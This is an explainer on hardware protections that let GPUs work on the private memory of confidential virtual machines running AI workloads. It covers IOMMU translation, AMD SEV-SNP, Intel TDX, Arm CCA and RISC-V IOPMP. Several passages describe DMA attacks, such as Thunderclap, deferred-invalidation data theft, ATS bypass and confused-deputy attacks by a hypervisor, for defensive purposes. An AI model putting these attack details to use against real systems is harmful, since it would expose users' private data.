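# Secure Direct Device Assignment for Confidential AI Workloads: IOMMUs and Protected DMA

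## Why confidential virtual machines and direct device access conflict

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) runs on hardware that protects its memory and processor state from whoever operates the computer. A hospital or a model developer can rent one from a cloud provider, load private records or a proprietary model into it, and expect that the provider's administrators and system software cannot read them. But most AI work runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator, a separate device that reads and writes main memory on its own. Secure direct device assignment is the set of hardware and software mechanisms that let such a device directly access the memory of one confidential VM while blocking other devices and the host.

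Virtual machines used devices directly long before confidential VMs were developed to hide their memory from the host. Direct device access was designed for systems where the host software is completely trusted, and confidential VMs remove that assumption. Most of the mechanisms in the later sections address the resulting problems.

### How software and devices exchange data

A program reaches memory through the processor's memory-management hardware, which translates the program's virtual addresses into physical ones and blocks access to those the program isn't allowed to use. Devices add two more paths to memory.

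A driver, the software that operates a device, sends the device short messages through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The machine gives the device's control registers addresses that look like memory addresses, and a write to one of them goes to the device instead of memory. Drivers use these registers to reset a device, point it at a queue of work, or tell it that new work has arrived.

Devices transfer bulk data by direct memory access (DMA). The driver prepares a buffer in main memory and gives the device the buffer's address. The device then reads or writes the buffer while the processor does other work. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, a manual for Linux driver developers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains that DMA does not pass through the processor's virtual memory system, so the device cannot use the driver's virtual address for the buffer. On many machines, a separate input-output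 memory management unit (IOMMU) translates and checks the addresses that devices send.

Server GPUs mostly connect over PCI Express, a standard for high-speed links that carry requests as packets, sometimes through switches. A memory read request contains an address, a length and a requester ID, which identifies the sender by bus, device and function number. The ID 01:00.1 means bus 1, device 0, function 1. Host software can also access each device's configuration space, a set of standard fields it uses to discover the device and choose the addresses where the device's registers appear.

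### Giving a virtual machine its own device

The hypervisor is the host software that creates virtual machines and assigns memory and devices to them. It can give a virtual machine an emulated device and relay every request to real hardware, which is flexible but slow. With direct device assignment, it gives the virtual machine a physical device, or part of one, and no longer relays data between them.

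In Linux, the VFIO framework does this job. An administrator detaches the device from the host's driver and attaches it to VFIO, the host sets up the IOMMU so that the device can reach the virtual machine's memory, and the driver inside the virtual machine takes over. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, direct assignment greatly reduces latency, increases bandwidth, and lets the virtual machine use the same drivers as a physical machine. The page also ranks DMA as the greatest risk to system integrity, since a device with free access to memory can read or overwrite anything in it.

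One card can serve several virtual machines through SR-IOV (Single Root I/O Virtualization), a PCI Express feature that makes one physical device appear as many. The device has one physical function, which the host's driver controls, and several virtual functions. The host enables SR-IOV and chooses how many virtual functions to create, and each then has its own registers and its own bus, device and function number (Linux kernel documentation, *PCI Express I/O Virtualization Howto*, 2009). A virtual function looks like an ordinary PCI device to a driver.

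The running example is a GPU whose physical function, 01:00.0, stays with the host. The host has created a virtual function with requester ID 01:00.1 and assigned it to one confidential VM, which runs a language model for paying users. AMD (2023), in a white paper on its design for trusted devices, treats this division between host and guest as the natural one, but not every product follows it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes confidential modes that give one or more entire GPUs to a single virtual machine. The example is only an illustration for those GPUs, but the reasoning about memory access is the same for a whole device.

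### What a confidential virtual machine protects

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. Such an environment must prevent outsiders, including the host operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators and the machine's owner, from reading or altering the data and from altering the code.

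Two designs dominate confidential computing. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects part of one program. The programmer puts the sensitive part in encrypted memory and leaves the rest outside to communicate with the operating system. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, including the guest operating system, its drivers and every application. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA all use this second design. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, attributes the shift to confidential VMs partly to enclaves' poor input-output performance and lack of support for hardware such as GPUs. A confidential VM can run an existing application without source code changes and has room for a full GPU driver. But it also puts more code inside the protected boundary, and that code must be free of bugs.

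The hardware protects the guest's private memory and processor registers, but the hypervisor still starts and stops the machine, schedules it and decides how much memory it gets. Because the guest has to communicate with this untrusted hypervisor, its memory is divided into private memory, which is reserved for the confidential VM, and shared memory, which the host and the devices it controls can also access. Under Intel TDX, the guest chooses between them with a bit in its page-table entries, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page. All guest memory is private at boot, and Linux converts the buffers it needs for DMA to shared.

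Attestation lets the customer check that these protections are in force. The hardware signs a report that identifies the processor and gives its firmware version and a measurement (a cryptographic hash) of the software loaded at launch. The customer checks the signature and the contents before releasing any secret. For example, a key server can withhold the key to an encrypted disk until the report passes.

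### Where the two collide

In the running example, when software inside the confidential VM reads one of its private pages, the hardware can identify which VM the processor core is running. It can therefore confirm that the page belongs to that VM and decrypt the contents with that VM's key. A hypervisor that tries to read the same page gets no usable data.

The GPU sends a DMA request for the page. No processor core issued it, so the hardware has no running virtual machine to check it against. It has only an address and the number 01:00.1. On a conventional system, only tables written by the hypervisor link that number to a particular virtual machine. The hypervisor also picked the card, created the virtual function and configured it. The request looks the same whether the GPU is doing the guest's work or carrying out an instruction that the hypervisor wrote to its registers a moment earlier.

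If the hardware let such requests through, the hypervisor could use a device to bypass the memory protection. A hypervisor that cannot read a private page could have the device copy it to memory the hypervisor can read. It could also have the device overwrite the guest's code. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) classes this as a confused-deputy attack, in which someone without a permission gets a more privileged component to act on their behalf.

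Processor makers at first blocked all devices from accessing a confidential VM's private memory. AMD explains that SEV-SNP treats every device access as if it came from host software. The host can still assign a device to a confidential VM, but the device can operate only in shared memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur report the same default for NVIDIA's GPUs, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of those GPUs, lists this restriction among the limitations of the current architecture.

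Blocking devices from a guest's private memory protects that memory but creates two problems. The guest must copy everything it exchanges with the GPU through a shared memory region called a bounce buffer, which takes time. The host can also see whatever passes through the buffer. For a disk or network card, this second problem is often small, as AMD points out, because software already encrypts the data before the device receives it and the device never needs the plaintext. A GPU does need the plaintext to compute on it, so it must hold keys and take part in an encryption protocol of its own, which makes it harder to protect than a disk.

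Register access, which goes from the guest to the device, has a similar weakness. The hypervisor controls what sits behind the addresses the guest uses for GPU registers. It could map the registers in the wrong order, leave gaps between them, or put a different device there. A guest that checks only DMA could therefore still send commands to the wrong register or device.

Giving 01:00.1 safe access to private memory therefore requires protections that the old arrangement did not have to provide. The guest needs evidence of what the device is, and the device's configuration must stay fixed after the guest has checked it. The link must be encrypted, and the IOMMU needs a record of ownership that the hypervisor cannot rewrite. The PCI Express standard TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) coordinates these steps. *CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, noted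 that TDISP depends on hardware support and was not yet widely available commercially. AMD's white paper describes design goals, and the company warns in it that finished products may differ.

### What an AI workload sends across the boundary

The traffic between the confidential VM and its GPU contains nearly everything the customer wants to hide. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network that runs on other people's machines and is designed to keep model weights, data and execution state hidden from the machines' owners. For a language model, there are five kinds of traffic to protect.

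The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, move to the GPU when the model loads. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take 140 gigabytes. They are also the main asset of a company that sells access to its model. Prompts go to the GPU and results come back. Both are usually tiny compared with the weights, but may contain medical, legal or commercial secrets.

While a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values") for every token, or piece of a word, it has already processed, to avoid computing them again. This key-value cache normally stays in the GPU's memory, but serving software may move parts of it to main memory when space runs short. In a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number, one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, where the first 2 counts keys and values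 separately. The cache for a conversation of 10,000 tokens then occupies about 3.3 gigabytes, all of it derived from what the user wrote.

The rest consists of commands that specify which program the GPU should run, on which buffers, and in what order. Protecting them from tampering is at least as important as keeping them secret, because an attacker who can change a buffer address can redirect the results.

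### The adversaries

Four adversaries recur in the sections that follow.

- A malicious hypervisor, along with the rest of the host software and the administrators who control it. It configures the device, and it can read, change or replay any unprotected data between guest and device. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, add that it can feed malformed input to the guest's drivers, which programmers wrote on the assumption that hardware is honest. They also observe that nobody need suspect the provider of malice to want this protection. The host is a large body of software, and an intruder may have taken it over.
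- A malicious or impersonated device. This could be a real GPU running altered firmware, or some other card on the bus that sends requests under the number 01:00.1. Direct access raises the stakes here: once the guest admits a device to private memory, a bad device can do far more harm than one confined to a shared buffer.
- A tap on the link. Engineers routinely place PCI Express analysers between a host and a card to debug new hardware, and the same instrument can record a customer's weights as they load. A more capable version could alter or replay packets.
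- Another tenant, meaning a different customer on the same machine. In the running example this neighbour might be driving virtual function 01:00.2 of the same GPU and trying to reach its memory, or the confidential VM's, from there.

Confidential virtual machines normally don't guarantee protection against denial of service, because the host controls the processor time, memory and power supply and can withdraw any of them. Reshetova and Bilbao exclude such attacks for this reason, and the Confidential Computing Consortium also excludes them. In AMD's design, the hypervisor may take a device away from a guest at any time. The design guarantees that the guest's data stays secret and intact when this happens, but the customer's service may still go down.

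Sources differ on which physical attacks are in scope. The consortium includes basic attacks, such as monitoring a bus or plugging an attack device into a PCI Express port, but excludes invasive work on the chips themselves. NVIDIA draws a similar line. ANSSI reads the processor vendors' security targets as excluding physical attacks entirely, and it judges confidential computing too weak to withstand a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence. The designs are meant to resist the four adversaries above, but only testing can show how well a given product does so.

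## How an IOMMU limits the memory a device can reach

An IOMMU checks each DMA request that reaches it against tables that software keeps in memory, and blocks any request the tables don't allow. Engineers first designed IOMMUs so that a host could hand a device to a virtual machine without exposing memory that belongs to the host or other virtual machines. Operating systems later used the same hardware to defend themselves against malicious devices. Intel's VT-d, AMD's AMD-Vi and Arm's System MMU (SMMU) are all IOMMUs, and *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) describes them as broadly similar.

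### One request, step by step

The example below uses invented addresses and follows the numbered lookup procedure in *Data Structures*, a chapter of RISC-V International's IOMMU specification for the open RISC-V processor architecture. For now, the example assumes an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the hardware doesn't hide from the host.

The same page of memory has three addresses. The GPU uses an I/O virtual address supplied by the guest's driver. The guest's operating system uses a guest physical address, and the host physical address is the page's real location in the memory chips. The IOMMU translates the I/O virtual address into the host physical address. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB), and translation changes only the page number. The last three hexadecimal digits of the address give the position within the page and stay the same.

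Suppose the GPU requests 64 bytes of a user's prompt at I/O virtual address 0x40002A40 (0x marks a hexadecimal number). The request carries the requester ID 01:00.1. This ID has 8 bits for the bus, 5 for the device and 3 for the function, as RISC-V International explains in its introduction to the specification. Read as one number, 01:00.1 is 257.

The IOMMU uses that number to search the device table, which RISC-V calls the device directory. The table is a tree with up to three levels. With two levels, the upper bits of 257 select entry 2 on the root page, and the lower seven bits select entry 1 on the page below it (2 × 128 + 1 = 257). That second entry is a 32-byte record for the GPU's virtual function, which gives the location of the page tables and controls which kinds of requests the device may send. If the record's valid bit is 0, the IOMMU blocks the request.

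The first-stage page table belongs to the guest. It maps I/O virtual page 0x40002 to guest physical page 0x12345, so the address becomes 0x12345A40. The guest can use this table to limit the GPU to part of the guest's memory. This stage is optional, and when it is off, the IOMMU treats the device's address as a guest physical address.

The hypervisor's second-stage page table maps guest page 0x12345 to host page 0x9F3C7. Each table's entry has read and write permissions, and both entries must allow the read before the request can reach memory at 0x9F3C7A40.

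Suppose a faulty driver in the guest has mapped I/O virtual page 0x40003 to guest page 0x80000, which the hypervisor never gave to this virtual machine. The guest's table allows the access, but the hypervisor's table has no entry for guest page 0x80000.

| Step | Allowed read | Forbidden read |
|---|---|---|
| Address from the GPU | 0x40002A40 | 0x40003A40 |
| Device table | Valid record for 01:00.1 | Valid record for 01:00.1 |
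| Guest's first-stage table | Guest page 0x12345, read allowed | Guest page 0x80000, read allowed |
| Hypervisor's second-stage table | Host page 0x9F3C7, read allowed | No valid entry |
| Result | Memory returns the data at 0x9F3C7A40 | Fault, no data |

When a request faults, the IOMMU has the host's I/O hardware abort it and can add a record of the fault to a queue for software to read. In these records, code 13 means the guest's table blocked a read, and code 21 means the hypervisor's table did. A hypervisor may turn the records off, for instance when a crashed virtual machine produces a large number of them, but the device still gets an error.

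A GPU that runs several programs for one guest can also attach a process ID to each request. The IOMMU uses this ID to select the program's own first-stage table, which lets the GPU use the program's virtual addresses. The hypervisor's second-stage table applies to all the programs.

### The translation cache

These lookups are slow because the tables are in memory. Suppose both page tables have three levels. Each first-stage entry sits at a guest physical address, so the IOMMU needs three second-stage reads to locate it and one more to read it. That makes 12 reads for three entries. Translating the address of the data takes another three reads, and reading the device table takes two. The IOMMU would need 17 memory reads before the GPU could get its 64 bytes.

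An IOMMU therefore keeps recent translations in a cache, the input-output translation lookaside buffer (IOTLB). The delay from a miss depends on the rest of the machine. On a small embedded RISC-V system with simpler tables, *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) found that a miss added three memory accesses and could raise the latency of a single transfer by 300%. When the IOMMU could find its table entries in a cache it shared with the processor, the overhead fell below 2% of total running time for every program tested.

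Extra latency reduces a fast device's bandwidth once the device runs out of room for unfinished requests. If the host can buffer 32 KiB of a device's writes, a stream of 200 gigabits per second fills that buffer in 1.3 microseconds. When writes take longer than that to complete, the stream slows down.

GPUs put particular strain on the IOTLB. Markettos and colleagues recorded the addresses that network, storage and graphics cards used under real workloads. The network card kept reusing a few regions of memory, while the graphics card accessed small blocks scattered over much of it. They cite an IOTLB with 64 entries, which covers 256 KiB with 4 KiB pages, whereas 140 gigabytes of model weights fill about 34 million pages of that size. Using 2 MiB pages helps a lot, because the same 64 entries then cover 128 MiB and the weights need about 67,000 pages.

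Some IOMMUs have one cache (IOTLB) for all devices, and others spread several across groups of devices, according to *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025). Devices that share an IOMMU can slow each other down.

### Why taking access away is expensive

When a driver has finished with a buffer, the operating system deletes the buffer's mapping from the page table, but the IOTLB may still hold a cached copy. Under the RISC-V specification, ordinary writes to the tables do not update or invalidate the IOMMU's caches. Until software sends an explicit invalidation command, the IOMMU may unpredictably use either the old entry or the new one. Adding a mapping where none existed leaves no stale entry to invalidate, because the specification forbids the IOMMU from caching invalid entries.

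In strict mode, Linux invalidates the cached translation every time it removes a mapping. In deferred mode, it performs invalidations in batches, after 10 milliseconds or once 256 have accumulated, whichever comes first. Until then, the device can still use memory that the operating system has unmapped.

Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2024), in *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, measured what the delay saves. One invalidation took an average of 2,548 processor cycles on an Intel server and 6,968 on an AMD server, or roughly 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds. The slowest took more than 24,000 and 38,000 cycles. They then ran network traffic between two Intel servers over a 200-gigabit link:

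| IOMMU mode | Throughput (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|
| No IOMMU | 197.9 |
| Deferred invalidation | 197.7 |
| Strict invalidation | 140.4 |

Strict mode thus reduced throughput by 29%, while deferred mode reduced it by almost nothing. Slow hardware causes only part of the strict-mode loss. Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016), in *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks*, point out that processor cores must take turns adding commands to the IOMMU's queue, so waits get longer when many cores handle traffic at once.

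The delay in deferred mode is convenient but dangerous. Markuze and colleagues discovered the danger partly by accident, when a bug in their code overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of its removal and crashed Linux. Deferred mode can leave a buffer exposed for up to a thousand times as long.

Rajapaksha and colleagues used the window to steal data. They filled a storage device with a recognisable value and modified a network card to keep rereading addresses it had earlier used legitimately. Linux would free one of the card's buffers and give the same memory to the storage device while the card's old translation was still in the IOTLB. The card was consistently able to read the storage device's data this way. The Linux code that delayed the invalidations was real, but both devices and the IOMMU were emulated in software, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a physical card could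 do the same.

Researchers have proposed several ways to close the window without slowing I/O as much as strict mode does. Markuze and colleagues keep a fixed set of buffers permanently open to the device and copy data in and out of them, which achieved up to five times the throughput of strict mode on a 40-gigabit network. Rajapaksha and colleagues would add a bit to each IOTLB entry so that the IOMMU can disable the entry immediately and clear it later. In emulation, this was 12.7% faster than strict mode. In *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) instead reduce the time each IOTLB miss takes, and report strict protection with almost no overhead on unmodified hardware.

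Most of these measurements come from network cards, which can map and unmap buffers millions of times per second. They probably overstate how much invalidation slows a GPU in a virtual machine. GPUs make fewer and larger transfers, and Markuze and colleagues expect strict mode to add little overhead for them. A hypervisor also rarely changes the second-stage mappings of a running guest. For AI workloads, IOTLB misses may matter more than invalidations.

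### Gaps in the isolation

An IOMMU grants access to whole pages, but many buffers are smaller than a page. A network packet of 1,500 bytes takes up less than half of a 4 KiB page, and the operating system may use the rest for unrelated data. A device with access to the packet has the same access to everything else on that page.

The requester ID is another weak point, since the device itself writes it into the packet. Markettos and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a malicious device used a network card's ID to inject packets into the host through DMA. A bug once caused their own test device to forge interrupts in the same way. Markuze and colleagues assume that devices cannot forge IDs on a machine that uses only PCI Express, but that assumption is safe only if something on the path checks the IDs. Forgery is mainly useful for writing, because PCI Express returns the data from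 a read to the device that the ID really belongs to.

Access Control Services (ACS), an optional set of checks in PCI Express switches and ports, can do some of this. One check rejects a request whose bus number doesn't belong behind the port where it arrived. It doesn't distinguish between functions on the same bus, so a malicious card could still label requests from function 01:00.2 as coming from 01:00.1.

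Some traffic never reaches the IOMMU. PCI Express switches forward memory requests by address, so if the GPU sends a request to an address that belongs to another card under the same switch, the switch can deliver it directly without passing it up to the IOMMU, which sits next to the processor. Access Control Services (ACS) can make the switch send such peer-to-peer requests up to the host first. The IOMMU can then check them, but data moving between two GPUs under the same switch has to take a longer route.

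Linux sorts devices into isolation groups, also called IOMMU groups, based on which devices the hardware can separate. Devices that can reach each other without going through the IOMMU belong to the same group, and so do devices that share a requester ID. When VFIO assigns devices, it treats a group as a unit. If the GPU's virtual function 01:00.1 shared a group with a storage card, the host couldn't give that function to a virtual machine and keep using the storage card.

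Address Translation Services (ATS) creates a larger security hole. This PCI Express feature lets a device request a translation from the IOMMU in advance and store it in its own cache. The device then sets a bit in its memory requests to mark the address as already translated. In the default RISC-V mode, the IOMMU checks that the device has permission to use ATS and lets the marked request through without consulting the page tables. A device with that permission can therefore reach any memory in the machine by setting the bit on an address the IOMMU did not supply. ATS also makes it harder to remove a mapping, because the host has to rely on the device to delete its cached copy.

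The RISC-V specification includes an optional mode that limits the damage a malicious device can do. The IOMMU gives the device guest physical addresses instead of host ones, and passes every marked request through the hypervisor's second-stage table. The device can then misuse only the memory of the virtual machine it is assigned to. But switches can't route guest physical addresses correctly, so ACS has to send peer-to-peer traffic through the host. The mode also may not work with devices whose caches depend on host addresses. As an alternative, RISC-V International suggests authenticating the device's hardware and firmware, then trusting the device.

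### Thunderclap: what happened when a device lied

The Thunderclap study tested how well operating systems used these protections. Earlier attack devices mostly scanned memory for secrets, which a basic IOMMU setup prevents. Markettos and colleagues built a malicious device that also worked as a network card, by running a software model of a common Intel card on a reprogrammable chip with an Arm processor. The operating system loaded its normal driver, opened pages of memory to the card and gave it the packets' locations. The card could then access the rest of each page.

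They connected it to laptops, desktops and servers through PCI Express slots and Thunderbolt ports, which are external connectors that carry PCI Express. The table shows what they found in software from 2018 and earlier. The responses come from the paper and the Thunderclap project's website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*.

| Operating system | Use of the IOMMU | What the device could do | Response |
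|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | None | Read and change all memory | Microsoft added IOMMU protection for Thunderbolt in Windows 10 version 1803 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only with an optional security feature; one set of mappings for all devices | Reach almost all memory | Same as above |
| macOS | On by default; one set of mappings for all devices | Read private network traffic; run programs with full privileges | Apple fixed the privilege attack in version 10.12.4 |
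| FreeBSD | Off by default; separate mappings per device | Take control of kernel execution | The project considered malicious devices outside its threat model |
| Linux | Off by default; separate mappings per device | Read kernel data and private network traffic; reach all memory through ATS | Intel's patches for Linux 5.0 enabled the IOMMU for Thunderbolt and blocked the ATS attack |

Before testing the more complex attacks, the researchers turned on the IOMMU in systems that left it off by default. It still failed on macOS and FreeBSD. On macOS, every device could access all network buffers from startup onwards, so the malicious card could read another card's traffic. The buffers also contained pointers to functions that the kernel would later call, and changing a pointer made the kernel run code of the attacker's choice. FreeBSD gave each device separate mappings, but the card's own buffers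 still contained such pointers.

Linux kept its function pointers on other pages, which stopped that attack. The card got around this by never reporting that it had finished with a packet, so Linux left the page open while other parts of the kernel reused the space around the packet. In the simpler ATS attack, the card reported that it supported ATS, Linux turned the feature on, and the card marked its requests as already translated. ACS could have blocked these requests, but Linux did not enable it by default.

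The fixes were incomplete. Microsoft told the researchers that page sharing remained a concern, and Apple's change left other data in the buffers exposed. Rajapaksha and colleagues report that Linux later added bounce buffers to deal with partly filled pages. However, an IOMMU doesn't prevent a device from misusing memory it is allowed to access. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary user code to take control of an NVIDIA workstation GPU and make it corrupt driver data in memory that the IOMMU allowed it to write. This gave them full control of the host even though the IOMMU was enabled.

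### The hypervisor writes the tables

Thunderclap examined hosts that were trying to protect themselves. For a confidential VM, the host is the adversary, and it also configures the IOMMU. The hypervisor writes the device table and the second-stage page tables, decides which devices may use ATS, and sends the invalidation commands.

A hypervisor could mount a confused-deputy attack on host page 0x9F3C7, where the user's prompt is stored, by giving a network card under its control, say 02:00.0, a page table containing that page. The card's request would pass every check in the example above. The hypervisor could also turn translation off for the card, or map guest page 0x12345 to a different host page so that the GPU reads false data. The guest's first-stage table would not prevent these attacks, because the hypervisor controls whether the IOMMU uses it.

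An ordinary IOMMU therefore protects the host from the device, and one virtual machine from another's devices, but it doesn't protect a confidential VM from the host. *sIOPMP* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason confidential-computing designs do not rely on the IOMMU for isolation, along with page-sized granularity and the overhead of invalidation. AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA separately check who owns each page, using records the hypervisor cannot rewrite. Newer designs also put the device's own table entry under trusted control.

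## How processors block devices from protected memory

Confidential-computing processors keep devices out of private memory with a second check that doesn't depend on the hypervisor's page tables. The hardware keeps a record of which physical memory is protected, and the hypervisor either cannot change that record or can change it only under strict rules. The hardware blocks any device request that reaches protected memory, even if every page table allows it.

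The main designs keep different records and check them in different places.

| Design | What the hardware records | Where it checks a device's request | Result of a refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One reserved range of memory | In the processor's memory hardware | The device gets no enclave data |
| AMD SEV-SNP | An owner for each page | In the IOMMU | The IOMMU stops the translation and can log a fault |
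| Intel TDX | An ownership bit for each cache line | In the memory controller | A read returns zeros; a write causes a hardware error when the guest next reads the line |
| Arm CCA | A "world" for each page | In the SMMU | The SMMU aborts the request |
| RISC-V IOPMP | A list of memory regions for each device | Between the device and the memory bus | A bus error or blanked data, in one prototype |

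### Intel SGX: a closed range

SGX, Intel's design for enclaves, has the simplest rule. Firmware reserves a range of physical memory for enclaves when the machine starts, and the processor blocks all DMA to that range, regardless of which device sent the request or what the IOMMU's tables contain. In a comparison of protection methods, Feng and colleagues list the number of devices SGX supports as "none".

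To check an access, the hardware only has to compare its address with the two ends of the range. This suits small enclaves, but a confidential VM may use most of a machine's memory, and the host needs to add and remove pages while the VM runs. Designs for confidential VMs therefore keep finer-grained records.

### AMD SEV-SNP: an owner for every page

AMD processors record page ownership in the Reverse Map Table (RMP). Unlike an ordinary page table, which maps guest pages to host pages, the RMP maps each host page to its owner. It has one 16-byte entry for each 4 KiB page of physical memory, so a machine with 1 TiB of memory needs a 4 GiB table. The hardware finds an entry using only the host page number, so the lookup doesn't depend on any table the hypervisor wrote.

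In the running example, the user's prompt is on host page 0x9F3C7. If the virtual machine is confidential and the page is private, the main fields of its RMP entry might look like this (the guest number is invented):

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1 | The page belongs to a guest or to firmware, not to the hypervisor |
| ASID | 7 | The number of the guest that owns it |
| Guest page | 0x12345 | The only guest page number at which it may appear |
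| Validated | 1 | The guest has accepted the page |

The hypervisor still decides how much memory each guest gets, so it must be able to change these entries. It changes them with the RMPUPDATE instruction, which always sets the Validated bit to 0. Only the guest can set the bit to 1, with the PVALIDATE instruction. If the hypervisor changes the entry of a page already in use, the guest's next access to that page raises an exception.

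The guest must then stop, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*. If it validated the same guest page again, two host pages would have valid entries for it, and the hypervisor could switch between them unnoticed.

The processor and the IOMMU both consult the RMP, but the IOMMU applies a stricter rule to devices. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private page but lets it read one, because the read returns only encrypted data. AMD's IOMMU specification (2025) requires all device DMA to target memory that the RMP lists as hypervisor-owned, which includes the guest's shared memory.

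These lookups take time. AMD (2026) describes a feature called RMPOPT, which uses a smaller table to let a processor skip the RMP check for large memory regions that belong entirely to the hypervisor.

Sources disagree about whether the RMP prevents replay, an attack that puts old encrypted data back in memory so the guest reads a stale value. Feng and colleagues rate SEV-SNP and TDX as safe against malicious device reads and writes but not against replay, because encryption alone cannot show that data is out of date. The primer says SEV-SNP detects replay. Its account is more convincing for attacks through a device, because the device would have to write the old data to a private page and the IOMMU would block the write.

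### A private page and a refused request

Suppose the hypervisor maps the private page for the GPU, and the GPU requests 64 bytes of the prompt, as in the earlier example.

1. The IOMMU translates the GPU's address to host physical address 0x9F3C7A40, as before, and both page tables allow the read.
2. It looks up RMP entry 0x9F3C7, which shows that the page belongs to guest 7 and not to the hypervisor.
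3. It stops the translation, so the read never reaches the prompt. It can also log an RMP page fault, which includes the device's number, the guest physical address and flags for the checks that failed.

The result is the same if the hypervisor maps the page for its own network card, 02:00.0.

The hypervisor could instead use RMPUPDATE to take the page back. The GPU's request would then pass the ownership check, but the page would still contain data encrypted with the guest's key, which the GPU cannot use. If the hypervisor had the GPU overwrite the page and then returned it to the guest, the guest would get an exception instead of the altered data, because RMPUPDATE clears the Validated bit.

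The hypervisor also can't get around this protection by turning off translation for a device. When SEV-SNP is on, the IOMMU aborts DMA from any device whose table record is invalid or set to skip translation. The registers that turn the IOMMU on and hold the locations of its device table, command buffer and logs are locked too.

The IOMMU itself writes to memory, for example to report that it has finished a command. A hypervisor might try to direct one of these writes at a guest's page. AMD's specification therefore confines completion reports to a fixed range of memory. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the chip, marks this range in the RMP so that ordinary processor cores cannot write to it.

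### Gaps in AMD's ownership check

AMD has disclosed several flaws in how its IOMMU applies these rules. It disclosed the first one below in an August 2024 advisory (AMD, 2024), two more in a February 2025 bulletin on server processors (AMD, 2025), and two others in a February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026). AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* (April 2026) describes the last. The processors named below are generations of EPYC, AMD's server line.

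| Advisory | Flaw | EPYC generation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Invalid device-table records, combined with certain special addresses, caused faults that bypassed the RMP check | Third and fourth | Firmware |
| February 2025 | Invalid second-stage page-table entries caused faults that bypassed the check; a separate access-control flaw also allowed a bypass | Fourth | Platform and security firmware |
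| February 2026 | A malicious hypervisor could reconfigure IOMMU registers | Fourth | Firmware, plus an operating-system update |
| February 2026 | Security firmware did not fully flush the IOMMU | Fifth | Firmware |
| April 2026 | The IOMMU could access memory beyond the end of a host buffer without an RMP check | Third and fourth | Firmware and an operating-system update, then a restart of the guests |

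AMD found all of these flaws itself. Most threaten the integrity of a guest's memory but not its secrecy, though the incomplete flush threatens both. Their severity scores range from 2.5 to 5.9 out of 10, which may understate the risk to a confidential VM because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require high privileges, and a hostile hypervisor already has them.

Several of the flaws involved unusual cases, such as a fault partway through translation or a write by the IOMMU itself. A processor can therefore handle the ordinary path in the worked example correctly and still let a request through on a less common one. Customers can partly protect themselves by checking the firmware version in the attestation report against the minimum values AMD lists before they release secrets.

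The RMP also needs protection while the machine is creating it. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) showed that ordinary processor cores could control parts of the table's initial contents, and used this flaw to fake attestation and inject code into confidential VMs.

### Intel TDX before trusted devices

Intel TDX encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate key. Every memory request carries a key number, and the hardware reserves some of these numbers for confidential VMs and the trusted software that manages them, so devices cannot use them. Memory also stores an ownership bit with each 64-byte cache line to show whether the line is private.

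If a device tries to read a private line, the memory controller returns zeros, so the device doesn't get even the encrypted data. A write can destroy the line's contents, but the guest's next read then causes a hardware error instead of returning altered data.

AMD's check blocks a device's write to protected guest memory before it takes effect, whereas Intel's detects the corruption afterwards. Both keep the guest from using corrupted data. Under TDX, however, a device can still crash the guest by writing to its memory, because confidential VMs don't guarantee protection against denial of service.

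### Arm CCA: a world for every page

Arm's CCA divides physical memory among four worlds. The hypervisor and ordinary devices use the Normal world, confidential VMs use the Realm world, the Secure world holds trusted software, and the Root world holds the most privileged firmware. A table records which world each page, or "granule" in Arm's terminology, belongs to. The Root firmware controls this table, so the hypervisor has to call that firmware to move a page between worlds.

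The hardware consults the table in a granule protection check. Processor cores make this check on their own requests, and the SMMU makes it on device requests after translating their addresses. If a Normal-world GPU requests a Realm page, the SMMU aborts the request.

Unlike AMD's table, this one records only that a page belongs to the Realm world, not which confidential VM owns it. Trusted software separates the confidential VMs from each other by managing their second-stage page tables itself. The difference doesn't matter for a device confined to the Normal world, because it can't access any Realm pages.

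### RISC-V IOPMP: a list of regions for each device

RISC-V's Input/Output Physical Memory Protection unit (IOPMP) lists the memory each device may use. In the April 2023 design that Feng and colleagues describe, each device, or group of devices with the same permissions, has a source ID. Each ID maps to one or more memory domains, and each domain contains a set of entries. An entry specifies a region of physical memory and whether the device may read or write it. A network card's domain, for example, could have separate regions for incoming packets, outgoing packets and control registers.

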